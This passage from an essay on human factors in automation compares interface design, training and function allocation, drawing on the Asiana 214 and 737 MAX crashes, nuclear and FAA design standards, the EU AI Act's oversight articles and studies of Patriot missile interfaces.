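On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes how the pilot turned off automatic speed control without realising it.

The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. In this mode the autopilot flies towards the selected altitude, which was above the aircraft. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot had set it less than a minute earlier to 3,000 feet, in case the crew had to abandon the landing, and had apparently forgotten. The aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots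 in the cockpit noticed the change.

At 500 feet, the aircraft had slowed to the correct speed of 137 knots and was still slowing. The crew noticed the low speed and low flight path at about 200 feet, but did not try to abandon the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it could no longer climb away. At the descent rate recorded at 500 feet, about 1,200 feet a minute, descending from 500 feet to 200 takes 15 seconds, and reaching 100 takes another five.

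The pilot wrongly believed that the autothrottle would resume control of the speed after he had moved the levers by hand, and that an automatic feature would in any case keep the aircraft above a minimum safe speed. That feature existed but did not work in HOLD mode. Other Asiana pilots also had gaps in their understanding of the autothrottle. The NTSB listed the system's complexity as a contributing factor, along with inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and the airline's training.

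Another hidden connection linked the autothrottle to the flight director, a display that shows how to steer. Each pilot had a flight director switch. If both switches had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have changed mode and held 137 knots. The crew turned them off one after the other, following an informal practice at the airline, and one was always on.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the crew mismanaging the descent, monitoring the speed poorly and abandoning the landing too late. Contributing factors were fatigue, poor communication and weak supervision by the instructor, who was supervising a trainee captain for the first time. The NTSB also criticised the airline's policy of using automation as fully as possible, and thought that a pilot with more practice in flying the 777 by hand would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power.

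The NTSB concluded that both a simpler design and better training could reduce this kind of error. If the minimum-speed feature had also worked in HOLD, the pilot's belief would have been correct and instructors would have had no exception to teach. With the actual design, pilots had to remember the exception, because the word HOLD does not show that the protection is off. A low-speed alert suited to landing could have helped a crew that had forgotten, but Boeing had designed the aircraft's alert for cruising flight, where there is more time and height to recover.

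### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, and SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records 157 deaths. In both crashes, the crew could not overcome MCAS, an automatic system.

Indonesian investigators found that MCAS on the Lion Air flight relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS automatically pushed the nose down. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* reports that the head of the investigating committee called the design and certification of MCAS inadequate and confirmed that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training included MCAS.

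Boeing also followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Lion Air crew took longer, and did not understand what was happening or know how to resolve it. The NTSB noted that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions but did not clearly explain how to consider several alerts going off at once.

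The three-second assumption was a form of function allocation because it gave pilots the job of recognising and countering a false activation of MCAS. The interface therefore had to make that failure recognisable, and training had to prepare pilots for it. But nobody had described this safety task to the crew, who did not know that MCAS existed.

The Indonesian investigators also named other causes. AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* (2019) reports that nobody had detected the sensor's miscalibration and that records of problems on earlier flights were incomplete. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* also lists weaknesses in the crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication, some of which had already appeared in training. One investigator said that all nine contributing factors had to coincide for the crash to happen.

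Removing any one factor would therefore have prevented that crash, but the remedies would not have been equally useful elsewhere. Better training for this crew would have protected only their flights, while an MCAS that compared two sensors and switched off when they disagreed would have protected every crew from a single false reading. Written information was not enough. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this failure to the flight manual, but the second crash followed four months later.

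The NTSB recommended that the FAA make Boeing reconsider its assumptions about pilots, taking account of all the alerts they would face. Boeing would then have to change design, procedures "and/or" training where needed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). The wording leaves room for judgement, but also allows a manufacturer to choose training because it is cheaper than changing the aircraft. Endsley criticised both the cockpit interface and the way Boeing had handled human factors during design in testimony to a US House of Representatives committee.

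### Rules that join the methods

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviews of human factors engineering follow the order of design. Under its review model, NUREG-0711, reviewers examine how a plant's designers analysed and divided the functions, then the tasks and staffing, then the interface, procedures and training. The designers also have to validate the result by having crews operate a realistic simulator with the finished interface and procedures. These tests can reveal faults that the specialists on each part missed, though by then changing the division of work is expensive.

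Function allocation is the first step, but it may have the least guidance. O'Hara and Higgins found relatively few guidelines on allocating functions in adaptive systems. They also describe a strong financial reason to automate, since labour accounts for more than half of a nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs. A company that has promised to run a reactor with a small staff has decided much of the division of work between people and automation before anyone designs the interface.

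The FAA's design standard covers the agency's own systems and equipment, such as those for air traffic control, so it did not govern the Boeing cockpits. It distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), and it has rules for all three methods:

| Method | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Function allocation | Give users an active role, whatever the level of automation | For tasks with more uncertainty and risk, let the automation suggest an action but go no further |
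| Interface | Make failures of the automation unmistakable | Keep the number of modes small, and show whether the person or the computer should be doing a task |
| Training | Train users to change from automated to conventional operation | Teach how the automation functions and when it may be unreliable |

The standard also requires new automation to be tested with the complete system, both when the automation works and when it fails. Such tests could reveal a problem like the one on the McCain, where the transfer of control, the screens and the crew's knowledge were all weak at the same point.

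Some of its advice is in tension. It recommends that training stress interaction with the automation and problem solving rather than manual skills, but also that users regularly work by hand and be able to do any task the automation has replaced. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB wanted pilots to understand the automation better and to do more manual flying. An airline that spends more time on both needs a longer course or automation that takes less explaining.

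The EU's AI Act is less specific about the order of design. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or running critical infrastructure, to design them with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, reject or override it, and stop the system. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy", considering the staff's training and experience and where they will use the system.

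Article 4 began to apply on 2 February 2025. The law adopted in 2024 scheduled Article 14 to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems and replacing the companies' duty in Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy.

Article 14 requires more than interfaces have achieved in experiments. Many of the Berlin students followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning, so awareness of automation bias is weak evidence that a person will catch a mistake. The article also leaves most of the division of work to the supplier. One exception is that when a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, generally nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

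### Interfaces and training for weapons

Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons often treat the interface as a means of human control, because operators use it to monitor and stop a weapon. Puscas (2022) examined that idea for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*. She concluded that an interface provides effective control only if it is usable and its operators have enough training, and that good interface design cannot replace training.

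Her main example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. The displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and the operators were inadequately trained for such a complex system. The system acted unless they vetoed its decision within 10 seconds, which is level 6 automation in Sheridan and Verplank's terms. John Hawley, an army psychologist, later argued that such a system is in practice fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained, because the crew cannot use the veto well.

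Better training could help a crew judge a target faster, but it could not correct a false display or lengthen the 10 seconds. Only a different division of work, such as requiring approval before firing, would give operators more time. But a missile defence that waits too long may not stop a real attack.

Weapons that keep learning make training harder still. In a non-binding research report for governments, Puscas points out that a system may learn different things in training and in combat, so an operator's mental model can become wrong without warning. The operator's ideas, the system's behaviour and the situation all change together. Some designers have proposed interfaces that show what the system has learned, or that ask for help when it is uncertain. Puscas warns that such explanations add complexity and may weaken control.

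*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), an earlier study for the same institute, distinguishes an AI system that does what people expect from one that does it for reasons they can understand. An interface might serve either goal. Long practice may help operators predict what a weapon will do in familiar conditions, but to judge whether it will behave the same way somewhere new, they also need to know what its decisions depend on.

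### How far one method can make up for another

Some invented numbers show why the methods can depend on one another. Suppose that an operator handles a change of mode correctly only by both noticing it and knowing what it means. With an ordinary display, operators notice half the changes, and with a better one they notice 90 percent. With ordinary training they know what half the changes mean, and with better training 90 percent. If noticing and knowing are independent, multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of changes they handle correctly:

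| | Ordinary training | Better training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary display | 25% | 45% |
| Better display | 45% | 81% |

Improving either the display or the training alone adds 20 percentage points, but improving both adds 56. With the ordinary display, even perfect training could not raise the result above 50 percent, because operators would still miss half the changes. If the automatic system never made these changes, operators would need neither improvement.

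In practice, the methods overlap. Training can teach people where to look, so it may also help them notice relevant information. A display that explains a mode in plain words can replace some of the training, in which case the combined benefit would be smaller than the sum of the two separate benefits. To find out how the two combine, researchers would need to test neither, each alone and both together, and measure how people respond when the automation fails.

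Experiments seldom test these methods together. The closest is the University of Western Australia's experiment in which messages telling people to check carefully did not increase the benefit of a more transparent display. But such messages are a weak form of training, and the result does not show what effect practice at finding the automated aid's mistakes would have.

Other results suggest that the display and practice support each other. In one of the other vehicle experiments, the fuller display improved people's judgement of the advice only after practice, though the researchers had not set out to test the effect of practice. Seppelt and Lee's drivers, by contrast, needed no explanation of their cruise control display, perhaps because its shape changed continuously with the traffic they were watching.

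The evidence on combining function allocation with displays is also indirect. In the nuclear simulator, transparent displays helped operators who worked with many separate controllers but not those who supervised a single agent, and the displays also differed in form between the two arrangements. If a plant owner moves from separate controllers to one agent, they therefore cannot assume that the same display principle will still work, and would have to test it with crews trained for the new arrangement.
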